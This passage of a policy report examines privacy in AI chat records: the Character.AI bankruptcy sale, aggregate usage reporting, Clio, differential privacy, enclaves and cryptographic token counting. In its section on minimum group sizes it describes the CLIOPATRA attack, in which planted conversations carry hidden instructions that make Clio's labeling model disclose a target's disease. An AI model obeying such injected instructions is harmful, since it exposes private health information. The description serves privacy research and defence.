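A government can also gain access to records when they change owners. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its models, brand and users' conversations up for sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites the attorneys general of 42 jurisdictions, who say that the data include chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors. It also reports that the data include IP addresses and the safety risk scores that the company gave some accounts.

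The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The offer, which also covered the brand, apps and models, comes to about $1.50 per American account. State officials complained that they didn't know who owned the bidder, which formed only in November. In *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, Faisal (2026) later identified the owner as a fund run by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

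Character.AI says in response that it is not selling data to a data buyer. The new owner will keep the service running, and existing users will keep their characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. This is better for users than a sale to an advertising company, and many would be upset to lose their chats. But the company can exclude minors only if it knows who they are, so the account of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult may still be transferred.

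Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" and found that a chatbot had told users their conversations were confidential. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a legal right to the data behind its models. EPIC's *AI Weekly* quotes a broader objection from Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who said bankruptcy lets a company out of its privacy obligations "free of charge".

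Since 2005, American bankruptcy law has restricted sales of personal data that would break the seller's privacy policy. A court can allow such a sale only after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise it. The court handling the Character.ai sale has ordered this review and plans to hear arguments on 7 and 8 December. The result depends heavily on what conditions the judge adds, because the standard sale contract left out all nine that 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Under an earlier $10 million version of the deal, the seller's privacy promises would have ended at closing, and the chats would have moved to the buyer without users' further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

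The judge could at least require the company to notify users and give them time to delete their accounts before any sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, about 1.9 million of its 15 million customers asked it to delete their data before the sale.

A later owner of the records could also fail or sell them, and each sale makes the conversations more likely to reach people who never made any promise about them. American agencies already buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. If Pfefferkorn is right that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, the Act would probably stop the new owner from selling conversations to the police, but it would not bind a broker that had obtained them some other way. Retention duties increase these risks because a company that must keep its records for years will still have them if it goes bankrupt.

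Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, a small fraction of ChatGPT's. If small companies like it held more of the records, the records would be less concentrated, but more of the companies holding them would fail and leave their logs to creditors.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Governments and the public also depend on AI companies for information about the models themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

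Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but a company would also have commercial reasons to withhold the evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgment that the hidden evidence supports the estimate. METR relied on Anthropic to supply complete data, and Anthropic could decline to cooperate next time.

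A regulator with legal powers would be in a better position, since it could demand the unredacted evidence, keep trade secrets confidential and punish false answers. But the evidence METR needed concerned research and the speed of progress, and a regulator could examine both without a log of what customers ask. Dependence on company data is a good reason to give officials the power to inspect companies, but it doesn't show that they need users' conversations.

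### Who should hold the records

Supporters of government access argue that the records already exist and that the only question is whether anyone accountable can see them. A company that can read all its users' conversations has power over them, and they can't vote its managers out. The supporters' best evidence is the Tumbler Ridge case, in which OpenAI's executives decided in private not to call the police. The threat reports and METR's redacted evidence also show how much the public has to take on trust.

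Companies decide which records to keep, however, and a right of access to those records can become a duty to retain them. The cases above also suggest that officials can do a lot without the text of users' chats. The attorneys general challenged the Character.AI sale using account numbers, contracts and the company's promises, without holding anyone's chats.

Civil liberties groups argue instead that a company and a government should restrain each other. A company can refuse an unlawful demand, and a government can punish a company that abuses its users. If both use the same database, each has less reason to object to what the other does with it. Two such groups, the ACLU and CDT, supported Anthropic in court with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

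The evidence on whether companies act as a check is mixed. Coinbase made the tax authorities narrow their summons, Google limited the police search in *Chatrie*, and Apple has taken the British government to its tribunal twice. But in August 2013 a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that no telephone company had challenged an order to hand over everyone's call records, after seven years of such orders. Refusal can also be expensive. In its dispute with the government, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that the ban would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban, so the government did not have to wait for a more willing supplier.

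Critics of concentration tend to overlook that large companies are better able to resist government pressure. A company with 30 employees would probably have accepted the US government's terms, but Anthropic could afford to fight the government in two courts at once.

A third group worries that new mandates would strengthen the companies that already lead. Small providers would have to pay for verification systems, secure archives and lawyers, while OpenAI and Google could spread the cost over a billion users. Other industries provide fairly good evidence for this. Complying with anti-money-laundering rules took a larger share of spending at the small banks described earlier than at the large ones. In a study of the General Data Protection Regulation, Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% in the week after the law took effect,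 and that the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. By the end of the year, websites were using as many vendors as before the law.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small providers. The EU's law on online platforms reserves its strictest duties for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Three companies account for about 88% of both measures in the table, so a similar threshold for AI would cover most of the market and exempt hundreds of small firms. But it would also exempt a service the size of Character.AI, whose users spent an average of two hours a day telling chatbots about their lives. Size thresholds suit taxes and rules about dangerous capabilities better than rules that protect people's most private conversations.

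The same group points out that users can avoid any mandate by switching to open-weight models, as companies could to avoid a token tax. Switching takes the skill and hardware to run such a model, and the British cybersecurity agency has already seen attackers use cheap open models. The best open models are only some months behind the leading ones, so a person who wanted help with something dangerous would lose little by switching. Most people will not switch, because a free chatbot on a phone is far easier to use. A general logging duty would therefore collect a great deal about people who ask about numb hands and divorces, and much less about careful criminals. It would still catch careless criminals, including some as dangerous as the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose ChatGPT conversations OpenAI could read.

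## Aggregate usage reports that hide individuals

A general logging duty would collect individual conversations, but some of what governments want to know, such as how AI is changing work, concerns the whole population. On 30 April 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the Workforce Transparency Act, which would let AI companies send the Labor Department aggregate reports, which summarize many people's use and are meant to reveal nothing about any one of them.

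### What the bill would collect

The text, U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), lets AI companies, and businesses that buy AI under negotiated contracts, submit four kinds of totals:

- how use divides among broad tasks, such as writing, coding, research and translation
- the same division by state or metropolitan area
- the same division by adult age range
- changes over time

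Companies do not have to take part, and federal agencies may not hold a refusal against them. The figures must be at least 91 days old, and a company's first submission can cover the previous two years. A company may not submit figures about a particular employer, data it has promised customers to protect, or anything it could reasonably link to a person. The Labor Department would publish the combined figures without naming the companies.

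The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) rests on the view that AI is so far changing jobs more than eliminating them. Aggregate usage totals could show that translation requests in Ohio had doubled in a year, but not whether Ohio's translators had lost work, because providers have records of requests, not payrolls.

Other bills would address that question more directly, without using providers' records or any information about what people type. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists one from Senator Josh Hawley that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs every quarter. Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026) focuses on federal labor surveys that already track technological change. Surveys are slower than usage records,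 though, and people may misremember how they used AI last month.

Hiding the companies' names would also make the totals hard to interpret. If a provider popular with programmers joined, coding's share of usage would jump even if nobody had changed their habits, and outside researchers would not know why. If only two companies took part, each could subtract its own figures from the totals and learn the other's.

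### How Clio turns conversations into totals

Metering records can't separate coding from translation, so a provider has to sort conversations by their content. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. For the question about the numb hand, the steps would be roughly these:

1. **Extract.** A small model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic calls the answers facets. The model has instructions to omit personal details, so it might write "asks whether a lasting symptom needs a doctor".
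2. **Group.** Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Name.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, such as "Advise on whether symptoms need medical care".
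5. **Check.** A model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

Analysts see the descriptions and counts but not the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Real conversations are less focused than invented ones, but human reviewers found that 96% of Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations were accurate.

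To test privacy, researchers had a model check 5,000 real conversations for details that could identify a person or a small group. It found them in about 10% of the original conversations, in 1.5% of the summaries from the first step, and in none of the final descriptions. The model was right 98% of the time on a separate test. But it could judge only whether a description looked identifying, not what someone who already knew a little about a user could work out from it.

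Anthropic can also turn these protections off. When it uses Clio to find abuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam this way. A government that came to rely on Clio's totals would know that the same tool could be used to identify individual users.

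### How OpenAI and Anthropic studied their users

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents a September 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. Software removed identifying details, and then a model sorted the messages by type, so no researcher read them. About 30% of use was for work. For some comparisons, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the researchers used a "data clean room" that accepted only approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. In his newsletter, forklightning, Deming calls sorting messages "an art rather than a science", partly because a message rarely shows its full context.

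The study also found that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. That figure identifies nobody, but to calculate it OpenAI had to examine the first names of individual users. The age ranges in Warner's bill have the same drawback, because a provider can't report use by age unless it knows or guesses how old each user is.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford chose the research questions. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the groups only descriptions and counts. It could review their work for accuracy, privacy, its own confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, but it had no other say over what they published. The Stanford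 group found that in more than half of the conversations people were delegating consequential work, such as work that affects others or is hard to undo.

Because nobody could read the conversations, mistakes were hard to notice. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked there gave misleading results about Claude's users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected a badly worded question. It also warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one. A regulator that asked what risk each conversation posed would therefore get a report full of risks, even if most of the conversations were harmless.

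Both studies covered only consumer plans, although much AI use at work goes through company accounts. Warner's bill would let business customers submit data themselves, but it excludes anything their contracts protect, so its figures might also miss some of this use.

### Why a minimum group size is not enough

Even if every group in a usage report must contain at least 50 people, comparing two reports can reveal what one person did. Suppose one report shows that 60 people in a town asked about bankruptcy, and another, which leaves out people over 65, shows 59. Both totals satisfy the rule, but together they show that one person over 65 asked. If the town has only one user over 65, neighbors can work out who it was.

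An attacker can also fill a group with fake users. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* on their own copy of Clio, feeding it 1,000 public conversations and one invented medical conversation at a time. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

The attacker planted 49 conversations that mentioned the patient's age, gender and symptom, so that Clio would group them with the patient's own conversation. Clio kept only groups of at least 50, so it kept this group only if the patient's conversation joined it. The planted text also contained hidden instructions telling the model that names the groups to include the disease in its description. The researchers repeated this for 100 invented patients, with Clio running on four families of models. An attacker who guessed the disease from the known facts alone was right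 22% of the time.

| Models running Clio | Right about the disease, guessing when unsure | Found a disease in the report | Right when it found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

In another round, the researchers tested Clio's final privacy check on 163 descriptions that had revealed a patient's disease. The check approved all of them and gave the top score to more than half. The attack became much less effective with more data. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 2% of patients when Clio ran on Claude, though every disease it identified was still correct.

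Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it draws a random sample from a very large number of conversations and announces the sampling period only afterward. If it sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. This argument is convincing for an occasional study, but it would be much weaker for a government report that came out on a schedule and covered all traffic, since the attacker would know when to plant the conversations and most of them would count.

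Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London. In two weeks the auditors failed to identify any user, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. They worked from the finished descriptions, so the audit did not test attacks that use planted conversations. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes, which would force an attacker to plant more conversations but would not stop such attacks.

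Fixed categories like those in Warner's bill are safer than free descriptions, because a label such as "translation" can't mention a person's disease. Annamalai and colleagues argue that an attacker could still plant enough conversations to push a rare category over the minimum number required for it to be reported. They have not tried this on OpenAI's system, which uses fixed categories.

### Differential privacy

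Differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect what an organization publishes, and it does so by adding random noise. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one leaves out a single person's data. A method satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from D′ is in S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than e^ε, or about 2.7, times as likely with a person's data as without it. Suppose a neighbor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone asked a chatbot about bankruptcy. After reading the report, the neighbor could justifiably raise that estimate to 23% at most, even knowing everything about all the other users.

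The usual way to publish a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centered on zero and makes large values rare. The scale of the noise is the most one person can change the count, divided by ε. The standard deviation, which is roughly how far the noise typically moves the count, is about 1.4 times the scale.

Suppose 40 people in a county asked about a numb hand. If each person counts at most once, the Laplace noise added at ε = 1 has a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published figure would be within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time. An attacker who had planted 49 fake users could subtract them from the total but could not tell whether the remainder was a real person or noise.

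If the report counts conversations, and one person may contribute up to 50, the scale of the noise rises to 50 and its standard deviation to about 71. The noise would then be larger than the group about 45% of the time, and the published count could be negative. The table also includes a report that counts each person once in each of six task categories, so one person can change six counts.

| What one person can change | Standard deviation at ε = 1 | Compared with a group of 40 | Compared with a group of 400,000 |
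|---|---|---|---|
| One count, by 1 | 1.4 | 4% | Negligible |
| Six counts, by 1 each | 8.5 | 21% | 0.002% |
| One count, by 50 | 71 | 177% | 0.02% |

For a state or a large city, differential privacy would have almost no effect on the accuracy of statistics reported under Warner's bill. But the bill does not require it and leaves the choice of methods to later guidance and regulations. Counting each person once would also make the data less useful for labor statistics, because a professional translator who used AI 50 times would count the same as a tourist who used it once.

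The protection weakens as reports accumulate. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, so someone who appears in 12 monthly reports at ε = 1 has a guarantee of ε = 12 for the year. At that level, a result could be about 160,000 times as likely with the person's data as without it. To stay at ε = 1 for the whole year, an agency would have to make each month's noise 12 times larger.

### Summaries with a guarantee

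It is hard to add noise to a sentence the way one can to a count, so *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, has a model write each description from keywords instead of conversations. The system first groups the conversations with a method that is itself differentially private. According to *SHIP* (2026), a paper on a newer system of this kind, Urania then counts the keywords in each group and adds noise before selecting the most common ones. A surname that only one person typed would almost never be selected, so the protection doesn't depend on a model recognizing it as private. Google has since used Urania on real users' requests for images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

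Google applied the same principle to its Recorder phone app in October 2025, in a system it calls provably private insights. A model sorts the app's transcripts by topic inside an enclave, a sealed part of a processor, and the system releases only totals with noise added.

When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at ε = 25, it named the right disease in 15% to 51% of its claims, depending on the models, while against Clio it was always right. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. They chose these very weak privacy settings for comparison, and a real system should use a much smaller epsilon. The added privacy makes reports less useful, because Urania covers fewer topics than a system without noise. Its guarantee also applies to each conversation, not each person, so someone who returns to the same subject 50 times has much less protection than the stated epsilon provides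 for a single conversation.

### What totals can answer

Besides providing labor statistics, totals can show trends in misuse. If providers had published the monthly share of accounts flagged for hacking, the British cybersecurity agency could have compared those figures with the "marked rise" it reported in attacks since September. Totals can also show whether a policy works. California could use the yearly average time children spend with companion chatbots to learn whether its two-hour limit reduced that time, without seeing any child's conversation.

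Aggregate reports that hide every individual also hide dangerous ones, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. Aggregate reports also can't settle a complaint about one decision. Figures for all 400 applicants could show Ana that the hiring software gave lower scores to people with career gaps, but she would need her own record to learn that it had misread her diploma.

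### Who checks the figures

Under Warner's bill, the Labor Department could go to court over a knowing and willful misrepresentation, but it would have trouble discovering one because it would have no power to inspect a company's data. Outsiders could not check the figures either, because the published database would not show which company supplied them and the submissions would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

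The company can also affect the result without lying, through choices such as how to word the questions, which model answers them and which accounts to leave out. In its pilot, Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. It told the researchers why, and most readers would probably accept its reasons, such as not advertising ways around its safeguards. But a company under political pressure could use the same power to hide embarrassing uses.

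A government statistician could check a provider by planting conversations, as the attackers did, but with the provider's general consent. The statistician could open 1,000 ordinary accounts, request one translation from each, and see whether the provider's translation total rose by about 1,000. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would not hide the difference. The check would work only if the provider could not recognize the accounts and the report covered all its users. In a 1 in 1,000 sample, only about one of the planted conversations would appear.

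The Department could also test every participating company on the same set of invented conversations with known topics, as Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio, and publish how well each company sorted them. That would reveal a poor classifier without exposing any user. Inspectors would still need access to a company's systems, or a technical proof of which data the analysis had used, to find out whether the company had left real conversations out of its totals.

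## Sealed hardware and cryptographic totals

Inspectors who doubt a provider's totals could, in principle, check them with sealed hardware or cryptography instead of reading the records behind them. The same kind of hardware already lets a few companies answer people's questions without being able to read or keep them. If the technology works as its makers intend, a government could measure how much people use AI without anyone storing what they say to it.

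### A question the company can't read

Apple and Meta run the best-documented services of this kind. Both process requests in enclaves, which engineers also call trusted execution environments (TEEs). Suppose the person with the numb hand asks an iPhone about it, and the question is too hard for the model on the phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone then goes through these steps:

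1. It asks the server for an attestation, a signed proof from the hardware of which program is running inside. It compares the program's fingerprint with a public log that Apple can add to but cannot secretly edit, and sends nothing if it finds no match.
2. It encrypts the question so that only a few checked servers can open it. The machines that route traffic between them and the phone have no key.
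3. It sends the question through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's IP address. A single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without showing who made it.
4. The server decrypts the question, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes both. It also changes the encryption key for its disk at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

Apple also left out remote log-in and general-purpose logging, so its engineers see only a fixed list of measurements. Phones won't trust a new program until its fingerprint is in the public log, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the program. This delay is one weakness, because researchers may know that every phone is talking to the same software some time before they can find out what it does.

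Meta built Private Processing on similar lines so that WhatsApp could summarize messages without reading them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) says that the server stores nothing between requests, so the phone sends the earlier conversation again each time. In 2026 WhatsApp began offering Incognito Chat, a chatbot that runs inside the same system, according to PPC Land.

The most popular chatbots don't work this way, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all store consumer chats for at least a while. Google does have a sealed system, though, called Private AI Compute, which it launched in November 2025 for some features of its Pixel phones. It also supplies one to Apple. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple now runs some of its models, built with the technology behind Gemini, on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers. iPhone owners can therefore use these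 models with more privacy than the Gemini app offers.

### What researchers have broken

Before it launched Private Processing, Meta paid two security firms to look for flaws. NCC Group found 21 and Trail of Bits found 28, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) rates eight of its findings as high severity, and some of them defeated the attestation. The system took the program's fingerprint before it loaded certain settings, so a malicious employee could have used a setting to load software that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the server. Attestations also included nothing to show that they were recent, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have replayed its attestation from a fake server indefinitely.

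Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. Trail of Bits blames the implementation rather than the idea of an enclave, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the parts cost under $1,000 and that the device can extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestations. Someone with a stolen key can run an AI model on an unprotected machine and make it appear sealed, even under NVIDIA's checks. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media, and chipmakers generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.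 Software flaws also keep appearing. In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center disclosed StackWarp, which let whoever controlled an AMD server interfere with a sealed program without touching the hardware, and AMD has issued fixes.

In Google's data centers, Apple avoids relying on one manufacturer by requiring hardware from at least two independent vendors to verify any component that could leak users' data. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every machine in the system.

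Someone attempting TEE.fail has to get into the data center, so enclaves still protect users well against remote hackers and curious employees. They protect less well against a company that wants to cheat, because the company owns the building. This weakness matters more for a tax than for privacy, because Apple has little to gain from breaking into its own sealed hardware, while a provider that owed tax on every token could save millions with a $1,000 device. In the hardware survey cited earlier, Ansari argues that governance hardware needs to show signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but need not be impossible to break. To apply this more realistic standard, a tax office would have to visit the machines from time to time.

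### A meter that reports only the total

Meta already lets counters leave its enclaves after a review, because the counters contain no text. For a token tax, the program inside an enclave could count the tokens in each request and sign a monthly total. The tax office would check the signature, confirm that the attested program was one its experts had read, and learn one number from each server.

A dishonest operator could restart a server to reset its count, so each report would need a serial number and a running total. Then a missing report or a falling total would be obvious. The operator could also process requests on servers without a counter, but a phone that sends questions only to programs in the public log would not connect to those servers. Businesses that buy access through an API would need software that makes the same check.

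A commitment scheme can do the adding without a sealed machine. Torben Pedersen published the best-known version in 1991. For a customer who used *t* tokens, the provider picks a random number *r* and publishes

C = g^t × h^r

where g and h are fixed public numbers and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. The provider tells the customer *t* and *r* privately. Multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents, so multiplying the commitments adds the counts inside them:

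C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(t₁+t₂+t₃) × h^(r₁+r₂+r₃)

In this example, three customers use 0.4, 1.1 and 2.5 million tokens. To keep the numbers small, the calculation uses units of 100,000 tokens, g = 4, h = 9 and division by 83.

| Tokens used | t | r | Published C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 4 | 7 | 77 |
| 1.1 million | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| 2.5 million | 25 | 9 | 59 |
| Total: 4.0 million | 40 | 21 | Product: 63 |

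The provider gives the tax office only the two sums, 40 and 21. The office multiplies the published numbers 77, 16 and 59, divides by 83 and gets a remainder of 63. It then calculates 4^40 × 9^21 from the two sums, divides by 83 and gets the same remainder. It now knows that the customers used 4.0 million tokens, so at 50 cents per million the provider owes $2. The customer who used 1.1 million tokens calculates 4^11 × 9^5, divides by 83, gets a remainder of 16 and finds that number on the published list.

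Nobody else can learn anything about the customer's use from the 16, because every possible count has some *r* that gives the same commitment. For 200,000 tokens, that *r* is 0, since 4² is 16. With numbers this small, a provider could use this to claim falsely that the customer had used only 200,000 tokens. With numbers of the size real systems use, it could do so only if it knew which power of g equals h, and nobody knows how to calculate that. Someone other than the provider should choose g and h, so that the provider doesn't know that power.

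### How a provider could still cheat

The exponents wrap around, so a very large number behaves like a negative one. The provider could invent a customer who used minus 1.0 million tokens. The total would fall to 3.0 million and the tax to $1.50, while every real customer's entry would still pass its check. A range proof prevents this by showing that a committed number lies within certain limits without revealing the number. In the simplest version, the provider writes the count in binary, commits to each digit separately, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. With forty digits, the count can be anything from zero to about 1.1 trillion, but never negative. The cryptocurrency Monero uses range proofs to hide the size of payments.

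The provider could also leave customers off the list, and only those customers could notice. If 1 customer in 100 checks the list, a provider that omits 1,000 small customers has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going undetected. If it omits one very large customer instead, it has a 99% chance of going undetected. An auditor should therefore check the biggest customers' entries directly.

A provider could give two customers with identical usage the same entry and pay tax on only one of them. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for agents that buy model calls through a broker. The broker can count one genuine receipt twice and omit another, and the total still looks right. The paper's system gives every call its own identifier, requires exactly one receipt for each call that a provider accepted, and lets whoever holds the record of a missing call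 send it straight to the auditor. A list of customers would likewise need a unique identifier and exactly one entry for each customer, and a way for omitted customers to alert the auditor.

A commitment also proves only that a number has not changed, and the number may have been false from the start. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of auditing token bills and defeated all three. Against one method, a provider could inflate its count of hidden reasoning tokens by 1,469% on average, enough to turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. They conclude that an audit fails when the audited company supplies the evidence.

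Providers that bill by the token have a reason to report too many tokens, while a token tax gives them a reason to report too few. Commitments make these incentives counteract each other because the same entry supports both the customer's bill and the tax return. A provider that overcharges its customers therefore also raises its own tax. Like the comparison of tax returns with bills described earlier, this doesn't help where nobody pays by the token.

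Similar designs exist for electricity. Smart meters that report every half hour reveal when a household sleeps or goes on holiday. In 2011 Marek Jawurek, Martin Johns and Florian Kerschbaum proposed that the meter sign a commitment to each reading, so that a device in the home could calculate the bill and prove it correct without disclosing the readings. Alfredo Rial and George Danezis published a related scheme that year. Such schemes can easily handle different prices, because raising a commitment to the fifth power multiplies the count inside it by five. The main difference is that an AI provider counts its own sales, while a household's meter is a sealed box. The strongest design would combine sealed hardware with commitments by having an enclave do the counting and sign a commitment for each customer.

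A range proof could also enforce a capacity rule. If cloud companies had to report any customer above a set amount of computing, as Egan and Heim propose, a company could prove that each unreported customer was below the limit without disclosing how much computing that customer used. The proof would not detect customers who exceed the limit by splitting their work among companies.

### How ready each part is

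A signed count from an enclave shows that a known program did the counting. A zero-knowledge proof of inference would show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model or the text or requiring trust in a chip. Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier system that takes almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

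In November 2026 Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve handles 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip for a 400-billion-parameter model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. FlashProve's proofs also cover a whole-number version of the model, but companies serve models in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can lead to different answers. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, considers this mismatch a more fundamental problem than the overhead and proposes proving random samples of the real computation instead.

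At FlashProve's speed, proving the 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month that Google reported in 2025 would take about 4.6 million H100 chips running around the clock. A tax office could instead pick one token in 10,000 at random after the month ended, and proving that sample would take about 460 chips. Du and colleagues show that a provider can commit to the data first and produce the proof only if an auditor asks. But the provider must then keep the data, including the text, until the audit, so it would again be storing the conversations that the sealed system was supposed to avoid storing.

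| Part | State in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Enclaves that answer AI requests | In use at Apple and Meta | Whoever owns the servers can attack them physically |
| Signed token totals from enclaves | Near, since the counters and signatures exist | Servers outside the system |
| Commitments with range proofs | Mature | False counts, and customers who never check |
| Proofs that a given model gave an answer | Prototypes | Cost, and the whole-number version |
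| Meters built into AI chips | Research | No working prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carry them. Today's AI chips already count their operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and software can access them.

Enclaves add little computing overhead by comparison. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on private credentials, reports that many language-model workloads run only slightly slower inside them. Newer chips also close some security gaps. The links between chips are unencrypted in NVIDIA's H100 generation, according to Meta's white paper, but encrypted in the newer Blackwell generation, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

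### Proving age without giving a name

The credential on an iPhone request relies on a blind signature, which could also prove someone's age. Suppose a 40-year-old wants to use an adult chatbot without identifying herself. She shows her passport once to an issuer, perhaps her bank. Her phone picks a random serial number *m* and disguises it by multiplying it by r^e, where *r* is random and *e* belongs to the bank's public "over 18" key. The bank signs the result with its secret key *d*, which gives m^d × r. The phone divides by *r* to get a valid signature on *m*, which the bank has never seen. The chatbot can check the signature, but comparing its records with the bank's wouldn't reveal which customer the signature belongs to.

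This gives the outside identity checker described earlier a way to vouch for people without learning which services they use. It works only if everyone gets the same key. An issuer that gave one person a unique key could recognize that person's credentials anywhere. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists a similar flaw that could de-anonymize users if the keys were changed. Meta now distributes its keys through another company. By the end of 2026, EU countries are due to offer residents a digital identity wallet that can show a single fact, such as being over 18. A group of cryptographers warned in 2024 that the wallet's planned signatures would let issuers and services link a person's uses of it.

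An adult can still lend credentials to a child. Fully anonymous credentials also make bans useless, because a banned user can return with a new one. One way to enforce bans is a credential that always produces the same pseudonym at one provider and a different pseudonym at every other. Germany's electronic identity card has had this function since 2010. OpenAI could have used such a pseudonym to stop Van Rootselaar from opening a second account, even without knowing her name.

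### Checks inside the seal

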